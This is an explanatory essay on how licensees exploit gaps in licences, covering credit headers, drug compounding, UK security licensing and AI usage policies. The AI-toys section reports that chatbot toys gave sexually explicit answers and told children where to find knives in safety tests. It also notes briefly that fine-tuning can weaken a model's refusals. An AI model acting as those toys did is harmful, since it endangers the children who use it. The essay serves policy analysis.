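# How licensed intermediaries exploit gaps in their licences, and what this means for AI deployment

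## Licences, permitted uses and the kinds of gap

Governments and companies often control a risky good by licensing middlemen to supply it only to certain people or only for certain purposes. A pharmacy may sell morphine to a patient who has a prescription. A credit bureau, which keeps files on how people repay their debts, may sell a file to a bank that is considering a loan, but not to a curious neighbour. In recent years, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have similarly let other firms build products on their models, under published rules about what those firms and their customers may do.

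Each of these arrangements has three parties. The licensor, which may be a legislature, a regulator or a private company, grants the permission and sets its limits. The licensee holds the permission and usually supplies the good to the public. The end user takes the drug, reads the file, hires the guard or receives the model's answer. Licensors usually allow licensees to deal in the good only for named purposes, called permitted uses, so the same sale can be lawful or unlawful depending on why the buyer wants the good.

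Most of the problems arise because inspecting a pill or a file does not reveal the purpose it will be used for. Licensors therefore rely on written definitions as a proxy for purpose, and on self-certification, in which a licensee states that its use is permitted and nobody checks. Both leave gaps, meaning conduct that the purpose of a licence would exclude but its wording or enforcement allows.

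### Who licenses whom

A US credit bureau needs no federal permit to operate, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act limits the purposes for which it may supply reports. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* allows a bureau to supply a report "under the following circumstances and no other". These include a court order, the written instructions of the person concerned, and a request from someone who the bureau has reason to believe will use the report for credit, employment or insurance. They also include a "legitimate business need" in a transaction that the person started. The buyer must certify its purpose, but a general certification is enough. Data brokers, firms that gather personal information from many sources and sell it, can often stay outside the Act, and no general federal licence covers them. Separate statutes restrict particular kinds of data, such as drivers'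 records, and contracts with suppliers set many of the other limits.

State boards license US pharmacies and pharmacists. To handle controlled drugs such as opioids, a pharmacy must also register with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration. It may then dispense them on a prescription that a practitioner wrote for a legitimate medical purpose. Under federal rules, the pharmacist shares responsibility for judging whether the purpose was legitimate.

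In the United Kingdom, guards and door staff each apply for a personal licence from the Security Industry Authority, a public body sponsored by the Home Office, to work in the industry. Security companies can apply separately for the Authority's approval, which is voluntary. The end user is the shop, club or council that hires the guards, and its contract with the security company sets their daily duties.

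An AI deployer, a company that builds a product on another company's model, gets its permission from a contract. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement lets customers build its models into their own applications and offer those applications to end users. The limits are in a usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) defines this as a developer's policy on how people can and cannot use its model, and explains that developers make it binding by writing it into their terms of service or the model's licence. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit weapons development, real-money gambling and political campaigning, among many other uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also imposes duties for risky uses that it allows. For example, if a model recommends a diagnosis or the refusal of a loan, a qualified person must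 review the recommendation before anyone acts on it.

How much a provider can see of a model's use depends on how the deployer gets access to the model. Many deployers use an API (application programming interface), through which their software sends requests to the model on the provider's computers and receives the answers. The provider can therefore monitor the traffic and close a deployer's account. With an open-weight model, the deployer downloads the parameters (the numbers set by training) and runs the model on its own machines. The provider cannot see how the model is used there and has only its licence to rely on.

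Either kind of model may also allow fine-tuning. The fine-tuner trains a finished model on new examples, typically requests paired with the desired answers, adjusting its parameters until its answers resemble the examples. An insurer might do this to teach a model the vocabulary of claims. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse requests that the provider trained it to refuse. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, running it on their own machines with the customer's data. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* make the customer responsible for the datasets it uploads.

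### Statute and contract

The limits on credit bureaus, pharmacies and guards come mainly from statute, those on AI deployers come almost entirely from contracts, and those on data brokers fall somewhere in between.

One consequence is the kind of trouble a licensee can get into. Breaking a statute can bring in a regulator or a prosecutor. Breaking a usage policy mostly brings in the provider, and Anthropic lists what it may do: warn the user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. (Some conduct breaks both, of course. A fraudster who uses a model to write scam letters has more to fear than a closed account.)

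Contracts also change faster than statutes. OpenAI announced its latest revisions on 21 October 2026 and they took effect thirty days later, whereas Congress allowed a full year before most of its 1996 reforms to credit reporting took effect. A private licensor can also reverse its own changes. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register those applications. Since November 2026 it has required prior approval again, but only from services that give third parties direct access to its models. A company that uses a model to power its own application's features does not need that approval.

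Exceptions in a private contract are harder for outsiders to check than exceptions in a statute. The credit reporting statute has an exception for national security investigations, which lets a federal agency skip the usual notice to an employee before it acts on a report. Anyone can look up that exception and its conditions, which include a written finding by the head of the agency. OpenAI grants exceptions to its usage policy to specific partners, case by case. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply. Nobody can therefore tell from the public policy alone what a given licensee may do. Klyman saw the same problem in 2024: a firm in a restricted industry might negotiate a permissive contract while regulators and the public assumed that only the published policy applied. He also noted that the European Union's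 AI Act requires providers to disclose their acceptable use policies, but not to enforce them.

Finally, a contract is hard to apply to people who never signed it. Anthropic applies its policy to the end users of products built on its Claude models, and some of those people will not know which company's model they are using. In practice, the deployer has to pass the limits on to them. Licensors try to ensure this with a flow-down clause, which obliges a licensee to bind its own customers to the same limits. OpenAI's business agreement comes close to having one. The customer promises not to "permit End Users" to break the rules and takes responsibility for what they do in its application.

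### A gap, a breach and an impostor

People who write about misuse tend to confuse three things that call for different remedies. A hypothetical pharmacy rule helps to distinguish them. Suppose a state wants to catch patients who collect the same strong painkiller from several pharmacies at once, so it requires pharmacists to check a central database before they dispense more than seven days' supply.

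The owner of the pharmacy tells her staff to hand out exactly seven days' supply to the same customers every week, and never to open the database. This is lawful use of a gap, because she has followed the rule even though it no longer serves its purpose. Prosecuting her would fail, so the state has to rewrite the rule, perhaps by counting the total supply over a month.

A rival pharmacist next door dispenses thirty days' supply without checking the database, then ticks the box to say that he checked. This breaches terms that were already adequately worded, and tightening them would only burden the pharmacists who obey. The state instead needs an inspector to compare the ticked boxes with the database's log, and a penalty large enough to deter false entries.

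A stranger copies a third pharmacy's licence number from the certificate on its wall, opens a wholesaler account in its name and has the painkillers sent to a rented garage. He is impersonating a licensee. The pharmacy has done nothing wrong, so suspending its licence would punish the victim. The remedy lies with the wholesaler, which should have found out who was ordering.

Real cases do not always fit one category. A licensee that lies about its purpose commits a breach, but it also deceives the supplier much as an impostor does. US law recognises this overlap to some extent. As Wolters Kluwer's *Limited Credit-related Purposes for which Reports are Available* explains, a user who obtains a credit report under false pretences commits a crime, and the pretence may concern either the user's purpose or its name. The line between a gap and a breach can also be uncertain, for reasons that research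 on tax shows most clearly.

### Creative compliance

The owner with her weekly packets is practising what the socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet calls creative compliance, which means meeting the letter of a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. She developed the idea partly with Christopher Whelan, and in 1991 they published an article on how people resist changes to tax and accounting rules. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, McBarnet (2001) sorted responses to a tax bill into four kinds. Some people pay willingly, some pay while complaining, and some hide the money. Those with good lawyers may instead rearrange their affairs so that the tax does not apply.

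The lawyers look for silences in the law, which let them argue "where does it say I can't do that?" They also look for exemptions and exclusions, and reshape the client's business to fit inside them. Finally, they look for rigid definitions and thresholds, the more precise the better, because precision shows them exactly what the client can do without breaking the rule.

McBarnet's best example comes from company accounts in 1980s Britain. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts, so that investors could see the whole group's finances. Company B was legally a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of its board. So A would set up B with two equal classes of share, keep one and place the other with its bank. Each side appointed half the directors. A then owned no more than half the capital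 and did not control who sat on the board. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so A won every vote, while B's debts stayed out of A's accounts. In 1989 Parliament replaced the definition with a broader one based on actual control. Companies responded by setting up fifty-fifty joint ventures and arguing that neither partner actually exercised control.

The label "lawful use of a gap" is often provisional. McBarnet observed that nobody can say whether such a scheme is legal until a court has ruled, and that many schemes succeed because nobody contests them. An enforcer must therefore establish that there was a breach before it can punish anything. Even a scheme that loses in court usually escapes the stigma and sanctions of fraud.

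McBarnet's evidence comes from interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, and from worked examples. It shows in detail how creative compliance works but is weaker on how common it is. She calls the practice pervasive among leading companies but gives no rate. She also says it depends on motive and resources, which suggests that a licensor should expect more of it from a large data broker or a well-funded AI company than from a corner pharmacy.

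### Why a licensor inherits its licensees' incentives

Creative compliance involves two parties, one that makes a rule and one that is subject to it. Licensing through intermediaries adds a third, and political scientists have a model for this arrangement. In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) argued that scholars usually picture regulation as a regulator acting on a target, and so miss the intermediary that often stands between them. Regulators use intermediaries to do things they cannot do themselves, or cannot do as cheaply. Intermediaries know the trade, for example, and meet the target in person. Pharmacists see patients every day, most of whom the state board of pharmacy will never see.

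In licensing, the licensor is the model's regulator, the licensee is its intermediary and the end user is its target. The fit is imperfect because many of the intermediaries that Abbott and colleagues had in mind are auditors and certifiers, who earn a fee for checking someone else, while a pharmacy or an AI deployer earns its money by supplying what it is supposed to withhold from the wrong people. The pharmacy or deployer is also a target, since the licence binds it too. The model allows for such double roles, but they worsen the incentive problem.

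A pharmacist who fills a doubtful prescription earns the shop its margin and keeps a customer. If she refuses, the shop loses both, and the benefit goes to someone she may never meet. The pharmacy board sees only the record the shop keeps, not her doubt or her decision. Thousands of such decisions determine the rule that end users encounter, which can be much looser than the one the board wrote. In this sense a licensor inherits its licensees' incentives, because it has left the decision to them and they will weigh the effects on themselves.

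Competition adds to the pressure, because customers turned away by one licensee can try another, so careful licensees lose business to careless ones. Licensees also influence how licensors write the rules. They know the business better than the regulator does, and they have reason to recommend rules that cost them little to satisfy. Inspection firms, for instance, prefer document audits to field visits, and press regulators for standards that an auditor can check on paper. Licensees have similar reason to favour self-certification.

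Not every intermediary will exploit the gaps in its licence. A pharmacist has a professional licence to lose and a professional conscience, and a large company has a reputation to protect. These things restrain people, so the choice of licensee matters a great deal. The companion article *Enriching the RIT framework* (regulator, intermediary and target) treats selection as an important issue because intermediaries have goals of their own.

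A state board earns nothing extra when a pharmacy sells more pills. OpenAI is also a licensor, but it charges many customers by usage, so its revenue rises with the traffic it is supposed to police.

### Six places where gaps arise

- Coverage: the licence misses goods or people that pose much the same risk, such as credit header data (the identifying details at the top of a credit file) or guards whom a business employs in-house.
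- Exceptions: a permission meant for special cases stretches to fit ordinary business, as can happen with drug compounding, the mixing of medicines to order.
- Identity: nobody establishes who is asking, so an outsider can pose as a licensee, or a banned licensee can return under a new name.
- Onward transfer: a licensee passes the good to someone whom the limits do not bind, or who has never heard of them.
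- Supervision: nobody looks at what licensees do once they have the licence, or the licensor looks only at records that the licensees wrote.
- Penalties: the gain from a breach exceeds the likely punishment, once the licensee allows for the chance of never being caught.

Faults in a licence's coverage and exceptions mostly lead to lawful uses of a gap, because the wording allows them. Weak identity checks let impostors in. Poor supervision leaves breaches unnoticed, and light penalties do little to deter them. Onward transfer, such as resale, may break the seller's licence, or it may be allowed because the licensor forgot to forbid it.

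## Deciding who and what the licence covers

Whoever writes a licence has to decide whom it binds and which goods it controls. People outside that line can carry on without permission, and people inside it will notice. Sometimes they move outside it on purpose, as the companies McBarnet describes did when they set up subsidiaries that did not legally count as subsidiaries. Quite often nobody schemes, and the gap exists because the legislature drew the line to deal with one problem and a different one later developed outside it.

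### Guards on contract and guards on the payroll

The UK Parliament passed the Private Security Industry Act in 2001 to get criminals out of the business of selling security. It therefore aimed the licence at people who work under a contract for services, which in practice means people whose work a security firm sells to someone else. Guards and CCTV operators who work for a contractor need a licence from the Security Industry Authority, but a shop's own employee can watch the same screens without one. Door supervisors are the main exception, since they need a licence whoever employs them.

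The difference matters because the Authority checks each licence applicant's criminal record and requires a qualification, according to the Home Office's consultation paper *Manchester Arena Inquiry* (2025). For most roles the course costs between £220 and £350, on top of a £184 licence fee. In-house employers are exempt from these requirements, and while some train their staff well, others give them no training. Even a careful in-house employer cannot vet staff to the licensed standard, because it may request only a basic criminal record check. That check leaves out spent convictions (older offences that a person no longer has to disclose for most purposes), which the Authority's check can show.

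In May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The public inquiry found that two CCTV operators there did the same job, but the one employed by a contractor needed a licence and the in-house one did not. The chairman, Sir John Saunders, thought the distinction odd and saw no persuasive reason to keep it.

The Home Office's *Manchester Arena Inquiry Monitored Recommendations 7 and 8* (2025), an assessment of the policy options, acknowledges that the inquiry's chairman did not blame the licensing exemption for in-house camera operators for what went wrong on the night of the bombing. He did find that the people who monitored the Arena's cameras were inadequately trained. In-house operators had asked for training and their employer had not provided it, while the course for licensed operators covered how to recognise someone who might be carrying a bomb. This is decent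 evidence that exempt staff can end up worse prepared, but it does not show that a licence would have changed the outcome.

The exemption also lets people who lose a licence keep doing the same work. If the Authority revokes a contract guard's licence, perhaps because of a conviction, it cannot stop him from taking an in-house job. He and his new employer are using the gap lawfully. It is hard to judge how often this happens, since the Home Office is unsure even how many people work in in-house security.

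Security companies do not need a licence either, although their directors, partners, managers and supervisors do. When a company fails, the Authority can act only against individuals. The 85 largest members of its voluntary approval scheme account for about 65 per cent of the market, but anyone can set up a company and supply guards without joining, and the firms that would fail the scheme's checks have the least reason to apply.

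Two companies at the Arena had broken the Act. One used unlicensed staff to check bags. Its head of training had raised the problem and the Authority had confirmed that it was a breach, but the practice was still going on at the time of the bombing. The law already covered this practice, so the company needed an inspector and a penalty. The other company had licensed none of its staff, because people mistakenly thought it fell under the exemption for in-house employers. This was also a breach, but the exemption had helped to cause it. When the duty to hold a licence depends on the form of a contract, people can misread it in good faith.

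### What it would cost to move the line

Saunders made two recommendations about who the licence covers, MR7 and MR8 (for "monitored recommendation"). MR7 called for a review of the rule that only contracted CCTV operators need a licence. MR8 called for the government to consider licensing the contractors themselves. The Home Office consulted on both from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026 and said it had no preferred option.

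The first two options for MR7 were to do nothing and to run a publicity campaign encouraging better training. The Home Office expected little from the campaign, because employers with poor standards would have no incentive to improve. The other four options would extend the licence to progressively more in-house staff.

| In-house staff who would need a licence | Central estimate of net cost | Range |
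|---|---|---|
| CCTV operators | £88.1m | £63.9m–£114.4m |
| CCTV operators and security guards | £187.1m | £118.8m–£255.3m |
| The above, plus bodyguards | £331.8m | £264.0m–£420.5m |
| The above, plus key holders and cash couriers | £339.9m | £270.0m–£430.7m |

These totals consist of course fees and the time that staff would spend on training and applications. Licence fees cancel out, because the Authority receives what the guards and their employers pay.

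The steps differ widely in cost. Adding bodyguards costs about £145 million, more than adding all the in-house security guards, and according to the assessment it would bring little benefit because bodyguards have so little contact with the public, although the consultation paper notes that they work closely with families and children. Adding key holders and cash couriers would cost only about £8 million. A licensor that covered everyone to keep the rule simple would spend much of its money on people who pose little of the risk it was worried about.

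None of the figures includes a value for greater safety. The Home Office admits that it has no evidence yet for the benefits it expects, and plans to evaluate the policy once it is running. The case for MR7 therefore rests on consistency and on what the inquiry heard about training. That seems enough to justify licensing camera operators, which is the cheapest extension and the one most directly related to the evidence, but it is weaker support for the wider options.

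The Home Office also rejected some ideas that looked cheaper. It decided against giving in-house employers access to the fuller criminal record check because, although this would have helped careful employers, careless ones would not use it. It also decided against banning in-house security, which would have meant every guard had to come from a contractor, because it thought businesses need to be able to hire and train their own people.

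The options for MR8 were to tighten the rules for directors, improve the voluntary scheme or license companies. A company licence that tested identity, criminality, integrity, finances and competence would cost businesses about £45 million in fees over ten years, or about £25 million if it tested only identity and criminality. The government could recover roughly £5 million of either sum by dropping the individual licences for directors and managers.

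The Home Office proposed no exemption for small security firms other than one-person businesses, whose owners would still need individual licences. About 99 per cent of security firms are small or medium-sized, so exempting small firms would have left almost the whole industry outside the licence. Some of the worst offenders also close one company and reopen as another.

The body of the inquiry report had suggested a narrower licence, only for companies whose work might include counter-terrorism. The Home Office rejected that too, because it would be hard to tell which companies were doing such work at any given time. A company that guards a warehouse in March may be searching bags at a stadium in June. If coverage depends on an activity that licensees can take up and drop, the licensor has to keep checking who is doing it.

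The Home Office had promised to publish a summary of responses within twelve weeks of the consultation closing, which meant by early June 2026. In mid-June, nine years after the attack, it was still analysing them, according to its consultation web page, *Licensing of contractors who carry out security services and in-house CCTV operators* (2025).

### The top of the credit file

In British security, coverage depends on who employs the guard, and in American credit reporting it depends partly on which information from a credit file someone is selling.

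A credit file opens with identifying details: current and former names, current and past addresses, date of birth, telephone numbers and Social Security number. The industry calls this section the credit header. The rest records loans, balances and missed payments. The Fair Credit Reporting Act limits who may buy a "consumer report", but for decades the industry has treated a header sold alone as falling outside that term.

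The argument depends on how the Act defines a consumer report. Information from a bureau must pass two tests to count as one. First, it must bear on a person's credit worthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. Second, someone must use it, expect to use it or have collected it to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose the Act permits. The bureaus maintain that a name, an address and a Social Security number fail the first test because they have no bearing on whether the person pays her debts.

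The Federal Trade Commission, then the main enforcer of the Act, largely accepted this. In 1993 it agreed to change a settlement with TRW, at the time one of the big three bureaus, so that TRW could sell identifying details without treating them as a consumer report.

Much header data reaches the bureaus from banks, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 restricts what anyone who receives a bank's customer data may do with it. But that Act has broader exceptions, including fraud prevention and disclosure to people with a "legal or beneficial interest relating to the consumer". Data brokers buy headers in bulk, combine them with public records and sell searches to debt collectors, lawyers, private investigators and police. The customer commonly picks a permitted reason from a list on the screen. Criminals have also obtained access to such tools, which is a failure of vetting.

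Suppose a private investigator wants to find a woman who has moved away from a former partner. He would struggle to name a purpose that entitled him to her credit report, because she hasn't applied for anything or started a transaction with his client. For a header search, he needs only to claim one of the looser exceptions. If the claim is false, he has committed a breach, but the bureau that sold the header to the broker has lawfully used a gap. The woman's address is in the same file either way, and the danger to her comes from the address rather than her payment history.

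The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that now writes most rules under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, tried to close the gap in December 2024. Its proposal would have classified personal details by why a credit bureau collected them rather than by what they reveal. If a credit bureau had collected a name, address or Social Security number even partly to prepare consumer reports, selling it would have counted as selling a consumer report, and the buyer would have needed one of the Act's permitted purposes. The proposal would also have covered many data brokers that sell information on people's incomes, credit scores or debts, regardless of how their customers meant to use it. The agency argued that stalkers, scammers and foreign spies were buying this kind of data.

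The bureaus' trade body, the Consumer Data Industry Association, objected that fraud prevention and police work depend on headers. A bank can catch an applicant with a stolen or invented identity by checking whether the name, address and Social Security number belong together. Police use the same records to trace suspects, witnesses and missing children.

The objection is stronger for the police than for the banks. A bank that checks someone who has applied for a loan or an account already has a permitted purpose under the Act, while police have no general one. The Act lets a bureau give a government agency a person's name, addresses and employers, but a detective who wanted a Social Security number, date of birth or telephone number would often have needed a court order. Companies that look for fraud across many accounts, rather than checking a particular application, would also have had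 trouble finding a permitted purpose.

A natural compromise would have been to bring headers under the Act and add narrow permissions for fraud checks and police inquiries. The agency could extend the Act to headers, but it was badly placed to add the permissions. The Act's list of permitted purposes is closed, so an agency can interpret the purposes on it but only Congress can add new ones.

The agency withdrew the proposal in May 2025, under new leadership, which left the older reading of the definition in place. It said in the withdrawal notice that a rule was not necessary or appropriate at that time and that the proposal did not match its current reading of the Act, which it was revising. It had not answered whether a header in the wrong hands is as dangerous as the rest of the file.

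### Toys that run on chatbots for adults

AI companies commonly write one set of terms for people who use their own chatbots and another for developers who build on the same models. A child can be barred by the terms for chatbot users but not by the terms for developers.

In March 2026, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, published a study of this by R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their chatbots, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18. Developers who pay for access through an API face different rules. OpenAI lets toymakers build on its models as long as nobody uses them to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" a minor. Google forbids developers to put its Gemini models in products meant for minors.

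Cross and Erlich then looked for toys and found more than 20 that ran on OpenAI's models (da Costa, *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*). They also found at least five whose sellers claimed to use Gemini, including BubblePal, a talking device for stuffed animals, and the Miko robots. These counts depend on what toymakers advertise, which may be wrong. One toymaker, FoloToy, still offered OpenAI's models after OpenAI had suspended it for breaking OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked.

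Toys that look much alike on a shop shelf can call for different remedies. A company that puts an OpenAI model in a bear for four-year-olds, and keeps the bear's conversation clean, is using a gap, because OpenAI bans harm to minors but doesn't ban putting its models in toys for them. If OpenAI thinks its models are unsuitable for small children, it has to change the rule. A company that does the same with Gemini is breaching Google's terms, so Google needs to find the toys rather than write a stricter rule. PIRG found such toys by looking online.

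Cross and Erlich also applied to become developers themselves, under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", which might have prompted questions. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address, a credit card number and acceptance of the terms. Only Anthropic asked what the applicants planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. The exercise shows how easily a toymaker can get started, but no child used the chatbots, so it doesn't show how the toy would behave.

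OpenAI replied that minors deserve strong protections and that every developer who uses its API must follow its policies. It said it acts against developers who break them and runs classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, to help ensure that nobody uses its services to harm minors. It had said earlier that toymakers were responsible for keeping children safe and shielding them from unsuitable content.

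This has some merit, because a toymaker knows who its customers are and can add filters or limit the toy to a few harmless subjects, whereas a general chatbot has to serve everyone. The age limits are also weaker evidence than they look. The main US law on children's online privacy stops applying at 13, so a company may choose that limit to avoid the law's duties on collecting data, not because it has concluded that its model is safe for a 13-year-old and dangerous for a 12-year-old.

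Cross answers that these companies have not released child-safe versions of their own chatbots, yet let anyone with a credit card try to make one. Faye Park, PIRG's president, wrote in *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (2026) that the public should not let AI companies "outsource something as important as child safety" to firms the public knows nothing about.

PIRG's later tests of actual toys give both sides some support. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes the results for the seven toys PIRG tested for its November 2026 report. A stuffed panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find knives and other dangerous things. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. The bunny, sold for children as young as three, had failed in the same way a year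 before. FoloToy's bear had also failed badly in 2025, but this time it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. A toymaker can evidently do the job OpenAI assigns it, but some do it poorly, and a provider that asks no questions at sign-up cannot tell which ones.

Companies can avoid the developer terms, or the checks that go with them, in several other ways. OpenAI's renewed requirement for prior approval does not seem to cover a talking toy, since the toymaker uses the model only to power its own product. A toymaker can also run an open-weight model, so that it has no API account to apply for or lose. PIRG could not establish which model FoloToy was using after its suspension, and Landymore suggests an open-weight model as one possibility.

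Shops and lawmakers have begun to take their own action on AI toys. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew toys that PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). In a letter to the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators urged the agency to use its full authority over unfair or deceptive practices against AI toy companies. That authority has an advantage over a usage policy because it applies regardless of whose model is inside the toy.

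CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) describes a California state senator's proposal to ban making and selling AI toys for under-18s for four years. The age limit may have dropped by November, when *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), on the trade blog toynews-online.biz, reported that California would pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January.

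If that report is right, the choice of age could matter a good deal. In November 2026 more than 155 child safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay about toys of this kind. They found over 50 on Amazon's US site, and many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. A seller could argue that such a toy is not for under-16s. Whether that argument works depends on whether the legal test is the age on the listing or the age of the children the company is really selling to. The signatories seem to have seen the problem, since they asked for a halt to sales of toys "marketed to or likely to be used by" children under 16.

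### A test for coverage

A licensor can look for gaps like these before its licensees do. The work is tedious and needs no special expertise:

1. Describe the restricted act in plain words, without mentioning who does it or under what kind of contract. "Watches the cameras in a public place" is better than "supplies CCTV services", because the second phrase already leaves out the in-house operator. For credit headers the act might be finding out where a stranger lives. For toys it might be holding an open-ended conversation with a small child.
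2. List every party that could do it. Include the licensees' customers and the customers' own employees, along with subcontractors, resellers and people who have lost a licence.
3. List every product and type of data that would let them do it, including parts of the good sold separately. A bureau can sell a whole file or just its header. A model can reach the public through the provider's chatbot, an API, downloadable weights or a copy that someone has fine-tuned.
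4. Go through the combinations and ask of each whether this party could do the restricted thing, by this means, without a licence. Write down the exact rule that prevents it. Where nobody can find one, there is a gap. Where people are ignoring a rule that exists, the trouble lies in enforcement.
5. For each gap, estimate who would move into it and how much trouble that would take. A guard with a revoked licence needs only a job offer. Then close the gap, confirm that another law covers it, or leave it open and record why.

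The fourth step would have revealed all three of the gaps described here, but finding a gap is often easier than closing it. American regulators have known about credit headers since at least 1993. The obstacles since then have been disagreement about the definition and the fact that the data is valuable to people with good reasons for wanting it. The last step should therefore include the legitimate users, so that a licensor knows, before it changes what the licence covers, which of them will need an exception.

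An amended rule needs the same test, because it will also leave some people and activities just outside it. If the UK licenses in-house CCTV operators, it must next consider the receptionist who watches the screens for part of the day. The 2001 Act excludes people whose main job is not security and who respond to a "sudden or unexpected occurrence", such as a shop assistant who runs after a thief. The Home Office describes this exclusion more broadly, and expects it to cover employees whose jobs involve a small amount of CCTV monitoring, though watching a screen every afternoon is neither sudden nor unexpected. An employer that wanted to avoid the new licence could rely on the broader reading and split the monitoring among several receptionists, so that none of them would need a licence.

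## Writing permitted uses and exceptions

Licensors write exceptions for people whom the general rule would hurt, such as a patient who is allergic to a dye in the approved tablet. These exceptions look harmless because they usually cover few people, but they become harmful when a business works out how to use them for its ordinary customers. American sellers of weight-loss drugs did this on a large scale, and the wording of the law helps to explain how.

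### Two permissions to mix a drug

A manufacturer cannot normally sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Compounding is an exception, in which a pharmacist or doctor mixes or alters ingredients to suit a particular patient, for example by turning a pill into a liquid for a child who cannot swallow pills. The FDA does not review the compounded drug for safety, effectiveness or quality before the patient takes it.

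Congress set out the conditions in 1997, in section 503A of the federal drug statute. One condition barred pharmacies from advertising particular compounded drugs, which would have made it hard to build a mass market for them. The Supreme Court struck that condition down in 2002 as a restriction on free speech.

Ten years later the New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, shipped mouldy steroid injections to clinics around the country. About 750 people fell ill, many with fungal meningitis, and more than 60 died. The company's pharmacy licence allowed it to fill prescriptions for individual patients, but it was making drugs in bulk and had put invented patient names on some orders. This breached terms that were already clear. Congress still changed the law, partly because hospitals and clinics wanted ready-made stocks of compounded drugs and no existing permission suited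 the businesses that supplied them. In 2013 it added section 503B for these businesses, which it called outsourcing facilities.

Under Section 503A, a state-licensed pharmacy may compound drugs for an identified patient who has a prescription, and it does not have to meet the manufacturing standards that apply to drug companies. Under Section 503B, a facility may compound drugs without a prescription for each patient, but it must register with the FDA and meet those standards. Registering under 503B is voluntary, so a pharmacy that can get a prescription for every order can stay under 503A no matter how large it grows.

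Both sections restrict copies, since a company would have little reason to pay for clinical trials if a pharmacy could sell the same drug without them. National Law Review's *Not Joking Around* (2026) explains that a compounded drug is "essentially a copy" if it has the same active ingredient as a marketed drug, in a similar or easily substitutable strength, and the patient could take the marketed drug by the same route. A 503A pharmacy may not make copies "regularly or in inordinate amounts". An outsourcing facility may make them only during a shortage. It may also use a bulk ingredient only if the FDA has listed it as meeting a clinical need (the 503B bulks list) or has listed the finished drug as in short supply.

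A 503A pharmacy can avoid the restriction in two ways. While a drug is on the FDA's shortage list, the pharmacy may copy it freely. At any other time, the pharmacy's product does not count as a copy if the prescriber documents that a change to the drug makes a significant difference for the particular patient.

The FDA decides when a shortage ends, but it has much less control over what prescribers write. As Spencer Fane's *FDA and Novo Nordisk Warn of GLP-1 Telehealth Compounding Take Down* (2026) points out, the FDA stated in 2018 guidance that it generally did not intend to question a prescriber's documented decision of this kind. In the same guidance, the FDA set a threshold for "inordinate amounts". It would not act against a pharmacy that filled four or fewer prescriptions for a copy in a calendar month.

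Suppose a pharmacy fills 10,000 prescriptions a month for a weight-loss drug mixed with a vitamin. If the mixture is a copy, the FDA tolerates only four of those prescriptions. If a prescriber has noted that the vitamin makes a significant difference for each patient, the mixture is not a copy and the limit no longer applies. The legality of the business then depends on one line in each prescription, written by someone who may work with the company that sells the drug.

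### From a shortage to a vitamin

The weight-loss drugs known as GLP-1s imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Novo Nordisk sells one of them, semaglutide, as Ozempic and Wegovy. Eli Lilly sells tirzepatide, which also imitates a second hormone, as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Demand exceeded supply, and in 2022 the FDA put both drugs on its shortage list. The listing allowed pharmacies and outsourcing facilities to make copies in quantity, which served the purpose of the exception.

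The shortage exception also created an industry, with ingredient suppliers, online prescribers and customers who reordered every month. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, and gave compounders some time to wind down. Compounders sued to overturn the FDA's finding that the shortage had ended, and lost. *The Government's Warning Shot?* (Palmer and Koblitz, 2026) describes the exception as a door that, "once opened, is difficult to close".

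Many sellers then switched to a different exception. They adjusted the dose or added another ingredient, most often vitamin B12, and marketed the product as personalised. Some said the additions eased side effects. Saremi (2026) writes in *I'm an obesity expert* that no researcher has studied these combinations in people. He treats obesity by video, so he does not object to online medicine as such, but he has never prescribed a compounded GLP-1.

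The prescriptions often came from websites. Semuels (2026), in *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?*, describes Diane Kinkade, a 72-year-old with prediabetes and high blood pressure. Her own doctor declined to prescribe a GLP-1 because he thought the side effects outweighed the benefits. A telehealth site prescribed one after a brief questionnaire, and its partner pharmacy sent her compounded tirzepatide. Saremi cites a study of such sellers that found that clinicians had almost no involvement and that some orders cleared in under five minutes.

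The trade continued after the shortages ended. *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports a Gallup survey from July 2026 in which about 20 per cent of Americans on GLP-1 weight-loss drugs were not using an FDA-approved product. The number of users had nearly quadrupled in two years, so a fifth of them is a large group for an exception based on individual need.

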